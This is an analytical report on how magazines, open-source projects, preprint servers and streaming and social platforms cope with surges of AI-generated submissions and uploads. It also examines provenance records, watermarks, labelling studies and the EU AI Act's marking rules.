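The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld pays for stories and accepts them from anyone. In February 2023, according to Good e-Reader, it received 700 stories by people and 500 by machines. Its editor, Neil Clarke, blamed "side hustle" promoters who told their followers that magazines were a quick way to make money. Other editors had told him that magazines with higher pay and year-round submissions were being hit much harder than others (Willison, 2023). Clarke closed submissions that month.

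Clarke reopened submissions in March with a system much like the filter in the example. Software sends suspicious stories to a separate queue, which Clarke reads himself while his team reads the rest. He bans authors only when he is certain. A human-written story flagged by mistake usually waits an extra few hours to a couple of weeks, and he has published some of these. By his account, the system has since handled surges much worse than the one that made him close submissions.

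*2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the magazine received 14,805 stories in 2025, not counting those that led to bans. That was about 130 more a month than in 2024. Suspicious stories also rose by about 130 a month, so AI-assisted writing could account for the entire increase. Acceptances rose slightly.

The magazine has coped with the flood, but most of the burden has fallen on Clarke. Checking the suspicious queue has added a lot to his work and put on hold the magazine's short submission periods for stories in other languages. Clarke says he sees no sign in his data that false alarms have affected which stories he buys. But he can only count the mistakes he notices. If he wrongly concludes that a person's story is AI-assisted, he rejects it, and the error never appears in his data.

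### curl

The free program curl transfers data over the internet and runs inside phones, cars and televisions. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws in it, and it paid more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed flaws. According to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, more than 15 per cent of reports used to be real. In 2025 that share fell below 5 per cent while the number of reports more than doubled, so the maintainers found fewer flaws despite reading more reports.

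The curl project tried several remedies before ending its bug bounty. LWN recounts that a form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped a little. In one week of December 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counted twelve reports on HackerOne, the site that ran the bounty, and none was confirmed. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

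After curl stopped paying for reports, the junk stopped but other reports kept coming. By April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of reports that were confirmed back at 15 to 16 per cent, even though almost every report now involved AI. A month later the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Ending the payments probably drove away people who were only after money, but AI tools also improved during those months, so it is hard to tell how much difference the new policy made. Stenberg couldn't fully explain why curl had suffered more than Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid for reports but saw no similar rise.

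Valid reports also overloaded the maintainers, who had to write a patch for each one, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory, after having confirmed that the report wasn't false. They were so exhausted that they refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, which Stenberg called possibly their best decision in a long while. The version of curl released in October fixed 22 flaws, including one that could, under rare conditions, let an attacker run code on a user's machine.

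Since 26 October the curl project has asked people to report minor flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw, but says the maintainers saw no other way to cope. All these reports probably make curl's users safer, but they leave the people who read them worse off. Better submissions can therefore solve the slop problem and still leave too many reports to read.

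### arXiv

Researchers use the archive arXiv to share papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. ArXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in a year:

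- In October 2025 its computer science section began to insist that review articles and position papers (the academic version of opinion pieces) pass peer review elsewhere first. As 404 Media reported, arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of old rules.
- On 21 January 2026 it began to require first-time authors to find an established arXiv author in their field to endorse them. Until then, Library Learning Space (2026) notes, an email address from a reputable institution was enough.
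- By May it had set a one-year ban for authors who leave clear proof that they didn't check a model's output. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples such as citations to papers that don't exist and stray remarks by the chatbot.
- On 1 October it limited everyone to two submissions a month, which Boboris describes as a stopgap.

The preprint server's limit on submissions per author has not yet reduced the total. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers in October, about 4 per cent more than in September. One month is too short to judge the limit's effect, but a limit on each person can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting.

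arXiv's rule that review articles must first go through peer review reduces its moderators' workload by shifting the reading to journals and conferences. The unpaid reviewers there usually read far more closely than an arXiv moderator would.

### What each response costs newcomers

Almost any barrier will shorten a queue. The harder test is what it does to an honest person with no reputation or contacts.

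| Response | Example | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | Clarkesworld in February 2023, curl in July 2026 | No way in until the channel reopens |
| Entry fee | Suggested to curl, which declined | Money, and a means of paying across borders |
| Quota | arXiv's two papers a month | Little for most people |
| Identity check | arXiv's endorsement rule | Finding an established author who will vouch for them |
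| Invitation | Publishers that rely on trusted contributors | Exclusion, unless someone already knows their work |
| AI screening | Clarkesworld's separate queue | A delay, and some risk of a wrongful rejection |
| Ending payment | curl since the end of January 2026 | The lost reward |

Accepting submissions only by invitation is the most damaging response, because it ends the open submissions it is meant to protect. Wild House Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026) describes editors moving in this direction after a wave of magazine closures in 2023. An endorsement rule is milder but has a similar bias. The chair of arXiv's editorial council told Jones (2026) that the rule was mostly meant to "discourage very junior, unskilled people". It will also stop some skilled junior people who don't know anyone in the field.

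Quotas vary more than the table suggests. Few honest newcomers write more than 24 papers a year, so arXiv's limit should rarely affect them, although rejected papers count towards it. In September 2023, Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new books a day, which still allows over 1,000 a year and so can only stop extreme bulk publishing. A limit on total submissions from all authors is harsher, and it favours people who know the opening date and can submit at once. The magazine Strange Horizons, which didn't attribute its policy to AI, planned to close its general submissions in April 2025 after 1,000 stories.

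A $1 fee per submission is attractive because someone with one story pays a dollar and someone with 1,000 machine-made stories pays $1,000. In Spence's terms, the fee is a new costly signal, but it is easier to send for people who are richer rather than abler. A dollar is a bigger obstacle in Nigeria than in the United States, and Nigeria is one of the ten countries that send Clarkesworld the most stories. Stenberg also worried about handling refunds and foreign payments, and about deterring people with real flaws to report.

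Screening with a human check looks like the best of these options for newcomers, as long as someone is willing to do the checking, as Clarke does. Ending payment would burden newcomers even less, but a magazine that exists partly to pay writers can hardly do that.

Another option is to ask for proof instead of effort. Stenberg now advises people who report flaws to include a small program that triggers the problem. Maintainers can run it to check the report, so it doesn't matter whether AI wrote the program or whether the reporter is a newcomer or an expert. This approach doesn't work for short stories, because no program can demonstrate that a story is good.

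### The case for letting more people in

The extra submissions may come from capable people who previously lacked the time, the English or the confidence, though much of the discussion above assumes that most are unwelcome. The best evidence for this possibility comes from curl. According to Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good reports made with AI help even before the payments ended. The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) makes the broader argument against arXiv's limit in a post drafted with an AI model's help, objecting that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. On this view, work done with AI is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results.

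The evidence from job applications is mixed. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that workers with access to Freelancer.com's AI writing tool wrote better-tailored letters and were more likely to hear back from employers. Weaker writers' letters improved most. But the study compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. If every applicant for a job has it, they can't all rank higher, so the gains could largely disappear.

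It is also unclear whether good programmers with poor English were losing much before. Galdin and Silbert found that employers valued letters that engaged with the job, but found no clear sign that they valued correct grammar, a professional tone or a list of relevant skills. If they didn't, polishing someone's English removes a smaller barrier than one might expect. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters most but did not win them more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters.

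AI could also make ability easier to see. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in the podcast *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI tools blur differences in skill under some conditions and sharpen them under others. If the best programmers also get the most out of AI, their applications could stand out more. On Freelancer.com, AI seems to have blurred these differences on balance, at least up to mid-2024.

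Even when AI clearly helps, someone still has to read what it produces. In November 2026, Stenberg went through 45 problems that an AI scanner had reported in curl (*curl on OSS-Scanner*). Five were real security flaws and 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 were worth knowing about, but the maintainers had to examine all 45 to find that out.

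## How platforms filter, rank and pay for AI content

Clarkesworld and arXiv have a person check every submission, but large platforms can't, so they leave most of the sorting to software. Absorption means keeping a platform useful while the supply of AI content grows. It doesn't require AI content to be rare. If half the songs on a streaming service were AI-made and listeners still found the music they wanted as easily as before, the service would have absorbed the flood.

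### Six ways to hold back an upload

A platform can block a file at upload if software matches it to known spam or finds traces of a particular generator. Deezer's detector recognises the output of popular music generators such as Suno and Udio. According to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the company can extend the detector to similar generators once it has examples of their output. Producers can respond by switching to a newer generator or editing the output until the traces fade.

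Account limits rely on cruder signals, such as the number of uploads or the age of the account. Amazon, for example, allows three new books a day. Producers get around such limits by running many accounts. EDMO's *Weekly Pulse* (2026) describes Doublespeed, a system that manages accounts, distributes posts and simulates engagement to look like normal user activity. Producers can also reuse old accounts. The Facebook page Infinite Facts gained over 23,000 followers with mostly invented stories of kindness and heroism in Malta. It began in 2022 under another name and changed its name several times.

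Duplicate detection compares uploads with each other. Spotify's spam filter targets accounts that repeatedly upload the same track with altered titles or credits, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. Generative AI weakens this defence because producing a thousand different songs now costs little more than making a thousand copies of one. YouTube therefore uses a looser test, denying advertising income to channels whose videos vary little and look as if they came from a template. Producers can try to evade this test by changing the voice and pictures while keeping the same script, but a stricter test would also penalise people who make a series in a fixed format.

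When platforms rank an item lower, it stays online but fewer people see it. They rank mainly by how the audience behaves, such as whether viewers finish a video or swipe past it. Producers respond with bots that imitate an audience, or with openings that are hard to skip. YouTube is testing viewer surveys as another way to spot slop, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). Producers would presumably find it harder to fake the answers of randomly chosen viewers than to inflate view counts with bots.

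Platforms can also stop paying creators. YouTube judges a whole channel when deciding whether to pay, so some bad videos can end a creator's income from every video on the channel. That gives creators a reason to spread their videos over several channels, or to earn money by selling products or courses instead.

Finally, users can filter AI content themselves. In October 2025, Pinterest introduced a control for seeing less AI content in categories such as beauty and home decor, and TikTok announced a similar slider a month later. Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes fully AI-generated music from search results. These settings help only people who find them. They also depend on a detector or an honest label to identify the content, and the simplest way for producers to avoid them is not to disclose that they used AI.

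### When publishing pays

It pays to keep publishing as long as

*r* × *s* > *c*

Here *r* is the revenue from an item that gets past the platform's defences, *s* is the share of items that do, and *c* is the cost of producing and uploading one item. The producer therefore profits only if *s* is above *c*/*r*.

Suppose each item that gets past a platform's filter earns its producer $20. If an item costs $10 to make, the producer breaks even when half get through, so the filter must stop more than 50 per cent to make publishing unprofitable. At 10 cents an item, the producer breaks even when one in 200 gets through, so the filter must stop more than 99.5 per cent. At one cent, it must stop more than 99.95 per cent.

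A filter that strict will usually catch more honest work too. The platform can instead reduce *r*, the revenue from a surviving item. If it cuts *r* to $2, stopping just over 95 per cent of the ten-cent items is enough to make them unprofitable. If it pays nothing, it needs no filter against people who only want its money, though it still needs one against scammers and propagandists. In *Businesses are declaring war on AI slop* (Birchall, 2026), Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, argues for removing the profit.

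Deezer seems at first to contradict this reasoning. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports the company's claim that it filters out 99.9 per cent of AI-made music. With the invented figures above, that would cut average earnings to two cents per upload, less than the ten-cent cost. But AI uploads to Deezer rose from the 30,000 a day that Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reported for September 2025 to nearly 90,000 a day in October 2026.

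The likely explanation is that musicians usually upload through a distributor, which sends each track to many streaming services. Producers care about their total revenue across these services, and Deezer is one of the smaller ones. Even a perfect filter on Deezer would protect its listeners but give producers little reason to stop.

If that is right, uploads to Deezer should fall when a larger service stops paying, even if Deezer changes nothing. YouTube may soon provide a test. The A.V. Club's *YouTube is reportedly about to demonetize AI-generated music*, citing Variety, says that YouTube plans to end royalties for AI songs played through YouTube Music and YouTube Premium. The official announcement was expected on 7 December 2026. It is unclear whether the songs could still earn advertising money on ordinary YouTube.

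### Email spam and content farms

Email filtering is the best precedent for protecting users while the flood of AI content continues. The security company Symantec estimated that spam made up about 89 per cent of email in 2010, and its competitor Kaspersky put the share at about 47 per cent in 2024. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. A filter that blocked 99.9 per cent of spam in 2010 would have let through about one spam message for every 120 genuine ones.

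Spammers stayed in business despite filters because sending a message costs almost nothing. In 2008, researchers at the University of California infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and followed a spam campaign for an online pharmacy. Nearly 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or less than $8 per million emails.

Google had more success against the producers when it took on content farms, which published cheap articles written to match popular searches. Demand Media, the owner of eHow, often paid writers around $15 an article and relied heavily on Google for readers. In February 2011 Google introduced a ranking change, later known as Panda, that it said noticeably affected 11.8 per cent of searches. Google also found that the change affected 84 per cent of the few dozen sites that users of a Chrome extension blocked most often, which suggests that it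 was demoting pages people disliked.

An article that costs $15 to produce needs a fair number of readers to cover its cost, so a lower ranking could make publishing such articles unprofitable. An AI article that costs two cents can remain profitable after a much bigger loss of traffic.

Google's next big campaign, in March 2024, targeted "scaled content abuse", which means mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or AI write them. Google expected the changes to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40 per cent and later reported a 45 per cent reduction, but it did not publish enough detail for outsiders to check either figure. AI's share of the web kept rising, so the policy clearly didn't stop production, although it may have kept some of the new pages away from readers.

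The comparison with spam fails when people like the AI content they are shown. Hardly anyone wants spam, and each click on "report spam" helps improve the filter. But when millions of people watch an AI-made cat melodrama to the end, software that ranks by viewing time will recommend more videos like it. To remove those videos, a platform would have to overrule its audience's apparent preference, which an email provider rarely has to do.

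### YouTube

YouTube had rules against mass-produced video before the current flood of AI content. In July 2025, it renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content" and said such material had never been eligible to earn money. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting slop a top priority for 2026 while promising to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026).

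In early 2026 YouTube removed or emptied 16 large AI channels. Digital Camera World's *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"* reports that they had over 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views combined. That is about 7 per cent of the views Kapwing had counted for its 278 all-AI channels. In late January, Tubefilter (2026) still found several AI slop channels in its chart of the world's 50 most-watched channels.

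Kapwing estimated that the 278 channels could earn about $117 million a year (cited in Dömös, 2026, *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*). That averages about $420,000 per channel. The actual total would be lower if YouTube was already refusing to pay some of the channels.

In July 2026, YouTube named three kinds of video that can cost a channel its income: repetitive low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI-made people discuss sensitive subjects (TechNews, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！*, 2026). Tubefilter (2026) described the change as clearer wording rather than a new rule. Clearer wording helps honest creators avoid mistakes, but producers of slop can also use it to work out what to disguise.

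Constantin reports that some honest creators of "faceless" videos, who never appear on screen, already complain of unfair treatment. Even if a person spent weeks researching it, a history channel with a narrator and old photographs can look much like an AI channel with a synthetic narrator and invented photographs.

None of these figures shows whether viewers now see less slop. Kapwing tested a new account in late 2025, before the removals. Repeating the test would at least show whether a new user's feed has changed.

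### Music services

Deezer publishes far more detail. AI tracks made up 39 per cent of its daily uploads in January 2026, 44 per cent in April and more than half on peak days by the summer, but they accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent across the catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If the 85 per cent figure still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams.

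Royalties paid for fake plays leave less for genuine artists because many services pay from a limited pool, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Deezer excludes the fake plays it detects from royalties and keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. In July 2026 it began deleting AI tracks that had fraudulent streams or no plays for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

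Deezer reports these numbers itself and sells the detector that produces them. The numbers are also not fully consistent. Deezer says it detected 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, of which it had tagged 13.4 million by the end of 2025. The remaining 28.6 million would mean about 118,000 a day in 2026, more than Deezer says it receives. It may have found many older tracks by rescanning its catalogue. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) provides a rough outside check on the supply. It covers a study of releases in July 2026, in which AI use was also very common.

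Many listeners have AI music in their playlists, even though it makes up a tiny share of streams. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74 per cent of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists, while Deezer's data show that 57 per cent of people do. One AI song among 500 is enough to count. The gap still suggests that many people have added AI music without noticing, although 72 per cent of users want to know when a service recommends it.

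Spotify says it removed over 75 million "spammy tracks" in the 12 months to September 2025, according to BetaNews' *Spotify removes 75 million spam tracks and introduces stronger AI rules*. Spam also includes human-made tracks and simple copies, though headlines often present the removed tracks as AI tracks. In July 2026, TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* still gave the total as more than 75 million.

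Spotify's filter also targets tracks that last just over 30 seconds, the minimum for a play to earn royalties. A producer could make the tracks longer, but then each bot would generate fewer paid plays an hour. Such a rule is useful because it makes fraud less profitable without requiring anyone to decide whether AI made the song. The law firm Venable (2026) lists other tactics that the rule would not affect, including impersonating artists and setting up misleading artist pages.

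Carman (2026) reports in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* that Spotify began asking artists to disclose AI use in August 2026. eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown* quotes Spotify's policy head, Sam Duboff, calling engagement with fully AI-generated tracks "minimal". If he is right, Deezer's low listening figures may be due more to listeners' preference for music they already know than to Deezer's filter.

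### Meta, TikTok, Pinterest and Google

In July 2025 Meta said it had acted against about 500,000 Facebook accounts for spammy behaviour or fake engagement in the first half of the year, and removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated large creators. Neither figure shows how much of this activity involved AI content. Meta also began reducing the reach and income of accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's work, but this does little about original AI images, such as a picture of an invented hero.

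EDMO's examples from April 2026 show that AI content was still doing well on Meta's platforms. An Instagram account called "Rabbi Goldman" gained roughly 1.5 million followers by presenting antisemitic conspiracy theories as Jewish financial wisdom. A Sri Lankan influencer ran a network of Facebook pages that aimed racist AI-made posts at British audiences to earn money from advertising and traffic. These cases show that Meta's defences have gaps, but not how much AI content its typical user sees.

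TikTok's main published figure is the 1.3 billion videos it said it had labelled as AI-generated by November 2025. Readers can infer little about the average feed from that figure without the total number of videos or their views. Pinterest began labelling AI images in 2025, but it is hard to find outside measurements of how much its labels or controls have changed what users see.

In January 2025, Google told the people who assess its search results to give the lowest rating to pages made almost entirely with AI and with little effort or originality. These ratings help Google test its software but don't directly affect a page's ranking. Independent evidence is mixed, since search audits have found only somewhat less AI text in results than on the web as a whole.

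### Platforms with an interest in the flood

Platforms funded by advertising earn more when people watch more, whether a person or an AI made the video. They pay creators to hold viewers' attention, and several also supply tools for making AI content. More than a million channels a day used YouTube's AI creation tools in December 2025, according to PYMNTS's *YouTube Expands AI's Role in the Creator Economy*. Birchall notes that LinkedIn announced a crackdown on "generic" posts while adding a "rewrite with AI" button to the box where users write posts.

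This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since a creator may use YouTube's tools to fix a background and a LinkedIn user may need help with English. But a company that promotes such tools will find it awkward to penalize a post just for using AI, so it has to judge the post's quality, which is much harder to automate.

Some companies have built entire feeds of AI video. Meta launched Vibes in September 2025, and within weeks Dorn (2025) asked in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* whether TikTok's model could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot. OpenAI released its Sora app the same month. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that goes to short video.

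OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March 2026. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the version that other companies could build into their products. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of computing power at a time when AI companies were short of it. OpenAI might therefore have closed even a moderately popular app, so the closure is weak evidence that people don't want a feed made only of AI video.

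EDMO argues that critics should focus on platforms' payment systems rather than on the slop industry. That fits the producers' situation, since payment is the part of it that platforms control most directly. EDMO also asks whether some platforms want to weaken democracies, but it offers no evidence that they do, and advertising income is enough to explain their behaviour.

But advertisers can also pressure platforms to remove slop. Tubefilter reports that advertisers threatened to pull money from YouTube in 2025 unless it cleaned up. YouTube therefore has more reason to remove slop that embarrasses advertisers than slop that viewers enjoy and advertisers tolerate.

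### Where the flood has been absorbed

Email services have contained their floods of unwanted content, and music streaming services appear to have done so too, at least for listeners. Search engines have partly succeeded. Short-video platforms have not, judging by Kapwing's test, in which 21 per cent of videos were AI-generated, and by the enormous audiences of some slop channels. Facebook is harder to judge without better data on what its users see.

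Deezer and YouTube differ most in how people find content, since a Deezer listener can pick a favourite album while a Shorts viewer leaves the choice to YouTube. Deezer also loses little revenue by hiding AI music, because subscribers pay the same fee whether they play AI or human songs. YouTube would lose advertising income if hiding popular AI videos led people to watch less.

Cutting payments won't work on every platform. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*, reports an estimate by the detection company Pangram that 41 per cent of long LinkedIn posts show signs of AI. Most people on LinkedIn aren't paid by the view. They post to find clients, impress colleagues or get a job, and LinkedIn can't simply remove those rewards (*r* in the producer's condition).

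## Labels, watermarks and proof of origin

Platforms could sort content more easily if it carried evidence of its origin. A camera or an AI tool can attach a signed record to a file, a model can embed a hidden statistical pattern in its output, and a website can ask account holders to prove that they are people. Detectors can only estimate the origin from the finished text or picture.

### Signed records

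The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera first computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the image data. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash. The camera then writes statements about the picture, such as the time and the device, and hashes those too. Finally, it lists all the hashes in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key. *Content Credentials*, the standard's technical specification, calls the statements, claim and signature together a manifest.

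If an editor crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest and keeps the old one as part of the file's history.

A reader's software then checks the record in the order C2PA specifies. It finds the latest manifest and uses the signer's public key to confirm that the claim was signed with the matching secret key. It checks the time stamp and whether the signer's certificate has been revoked. Next it recomputes the hashes of the statements and repeats the process for earlier versions. Finally, it hashes the picture and compares the result with the recorded value.

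If a signed file passes every check, the holder of a particular key signed it and nobody has changed it since. The picture can still mislead, because the signature will be valid even if the photographer staged the scene or pointed the camera at a screen showing an AI image.

The company that makes the camera or software often signs the file, so the signature may not identify the photographer. CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, an add-on to the standard, lets a named person endorse the file separately. Readers also depend on a list of organisations whose certificates count as trusted. According to ImgKey, a website about the standard, somebody has to decide who belongs on that list, including whether a national government may join.

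### Watermarks

A language model often has several good candidates for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines which word the model picks, but in a watermarked model a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

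In a simplified version of this method, the model draws two candidate words at random, each with its usual probability. Every possible word has a score of 0 or 1, which is computed from the key and the preceding words and is effectively random. The model writes the candidate with the higher score, or either one if they tie. The chosen word scores 1 three-quarters of the time when the candidates differ, but only half the time when they are the same word.

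Anyone with the key can recompute the scores and count the 1s. Text from any other source should average 50 per cent 1s, while watermarked text should average 62.5 per cent if the two draws differ half the time. A watermarked 40-word passage would then average 25 ones instead of 20, but about one in 13 unmarked passages of that length would have at least 25 by chance. A watermarked 200-word passage would average 125 instead of 100, and only about one in 4,000 unmarked passages would reach that by chance. Real systems run more rounds per word, which provides more evidence from the same text, but short texts are still difficult to identify.

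Factual text is also hard to watermark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so there is no choice of words in which to hide the pattern.

The method favours "grey" after some phrases and "overcast" after others, so neither word becomes more common overall. Some critics argued that steering word choice must still make the writing worse, but Anthropic says Google found no significant difference in users' ratings when it tried the watermark on some of its Gemini traffic. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, holds that quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

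Image watermarks hide a pattern in the pixels. Developers can train one neural network to make tiny changes to a picture and another to recognise them, even after someone has resized or compressed the picture. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, Google designed its SynthID image watermark to survive screenshots, and OpenAI began using it in May 2026.

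A text watermark shows that a particular company's model probably chose many of the words, but not who came up with the ideas. If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the whole translation carries the mark. A missing watermark proves very little, because a person or another company's model could have written the text, or someone could have paraphrased watermarked text.

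### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Proof of personhood is meant to stop one operator from running 500 accounts, which marks on files don't do. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, for example by inspecting an identity document or, as the World project does, scanning their irises. It then puts a signed credential on the person's phone.

In a privacy-preserving version, the phone can later prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also produces a code that is the same each time that person uses that site but different on every other site. The site can therefore refuse a second account without learning who the person is.

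This would make it harder to evade quotas such as arXiv's two papers a month. But it proves only that someone used an enrolled person's credential to open the account. That person may have rented out the credential, or may use the account to post large amounts of chatbot text.

### How marks get lost

Signed records are easy to lose. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) note in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that a screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and that platforms which don't support the standard may strip it from uploads. C2PA suggests keeping copies of these records, called manifests, in a repository. Software could then find the matching manifest from a watermark or from a fingerprint of the picture's appearance, which, unlike a hash, survives small changes.

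Some generators add no record of origin. In March 2026 Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, found that images and videos from meta.ai apparently carried none, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can often switch marking off.

Text watermarks survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Anyone who wants to remove one can ask a model that doesn't watermark its output to rephrase the text.

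Even when a mark survives, most readers won't know about it unless the platform displays a label. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 (33 per cent). Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent, while TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool. Adobe's Andy Parsons, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

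Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved. But IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, so labelling can evidently work when both the toolmaker and the platform support it.

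These audits tested an easy case because they used fresh, undisguised files from well-known companies. In 2025 AI Forensics examined AI pictures already in search results. About half of those on TikTok had labels, as did 23 per cent on Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts.

### What a missing label means

Suppose that 20 of every 100 items in a feed are fake. If the platform labels 60 per cent of the fakes, 8 of the 88 unlabelled items are fake, or 9 per cent. If it labels 30 per cent, 14 of 94 are fake, or 15 per cent. If it labels one in seven, the rate Instagram achieved in March, just under 18 per cent of unlabelled items are fake, which is close to the 20 per cent there would be with no labels.

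A missing label is therefore weak evidence that an item is genuine, and people are right to trust unlabelled items slightly more. But unlabelled items can be slightly more likely than average to be deceptive when the platform labels only harmless fakes. Suppose only 5 of the 20 fakes are meant to deceive, and their makers have removed the marks. If the platform labels 12 of the 15 harmless fakes, deceptive items make up 5 of the 88 unlabelled items, or 5.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of the whole feed.

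Several experiments have tested how people react to labels. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with AI images and half with news photographs, and asked whether each event had really happened. Some participants saw labels on three of the six AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered perceived authenticity by about 0.09 for the labelled images and raised it by 0.019 for unlabelled images.

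That rise was arguably too small. Labelling three AI images cut AI's share of the unlabelled images from half to a third, so participants who knew this should have raised their trust by much more than two points. The effect seemed larger for genuine photographs (0.024) than for unlabelled AI images (0.011), though that difference could be due to chance.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which covers two experiments with 11,044 people, found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found that labels had a total effect near zero on trust in later unlabelled AI images. Labels made these images seem more authentic by implication, but they also made people more suspicious, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

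Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 Americans and Europeans whether claims were true, rather than whether pictures were real. People rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9 per cent of the time, against 82.1 per cent without one). But people who saw labels in the feed also believed more false claims that came with real photographs, and fewer true claims that came with AI images.

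Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The team measured this ability with *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of true claims that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false claims they accept, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations. The average fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. Someone with no leaning towards either answer would go from about 59 correct judgements in 100 to 58. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but labels are supposed to improve people's judgement. Most false claims that fact-checkers examine still don't involve AI. For example, pairing a real photograph with a false caption remains a common trick.

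### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use these systems must disclose deepfakes. According to the European Commission, they must also disclose AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Newspapers that review and take responsibility for their AI-written articles can therefore publish them without a label.

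These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to mark their output, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). That grace period has ended. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

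The EU also has a voluntary code that sets out how to comply with the law. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and Midjourney were not on the list, though the law applies to companies whether or not they sign.

The law requires marks that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but IPTC says no existing technique meets all four requirements. Someone checking for a watermark has to try each company's system, and may not have access. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company's text detector is open only to eligible organisations, such as regulators and fact-checkers, and to businesses that must check their own output.

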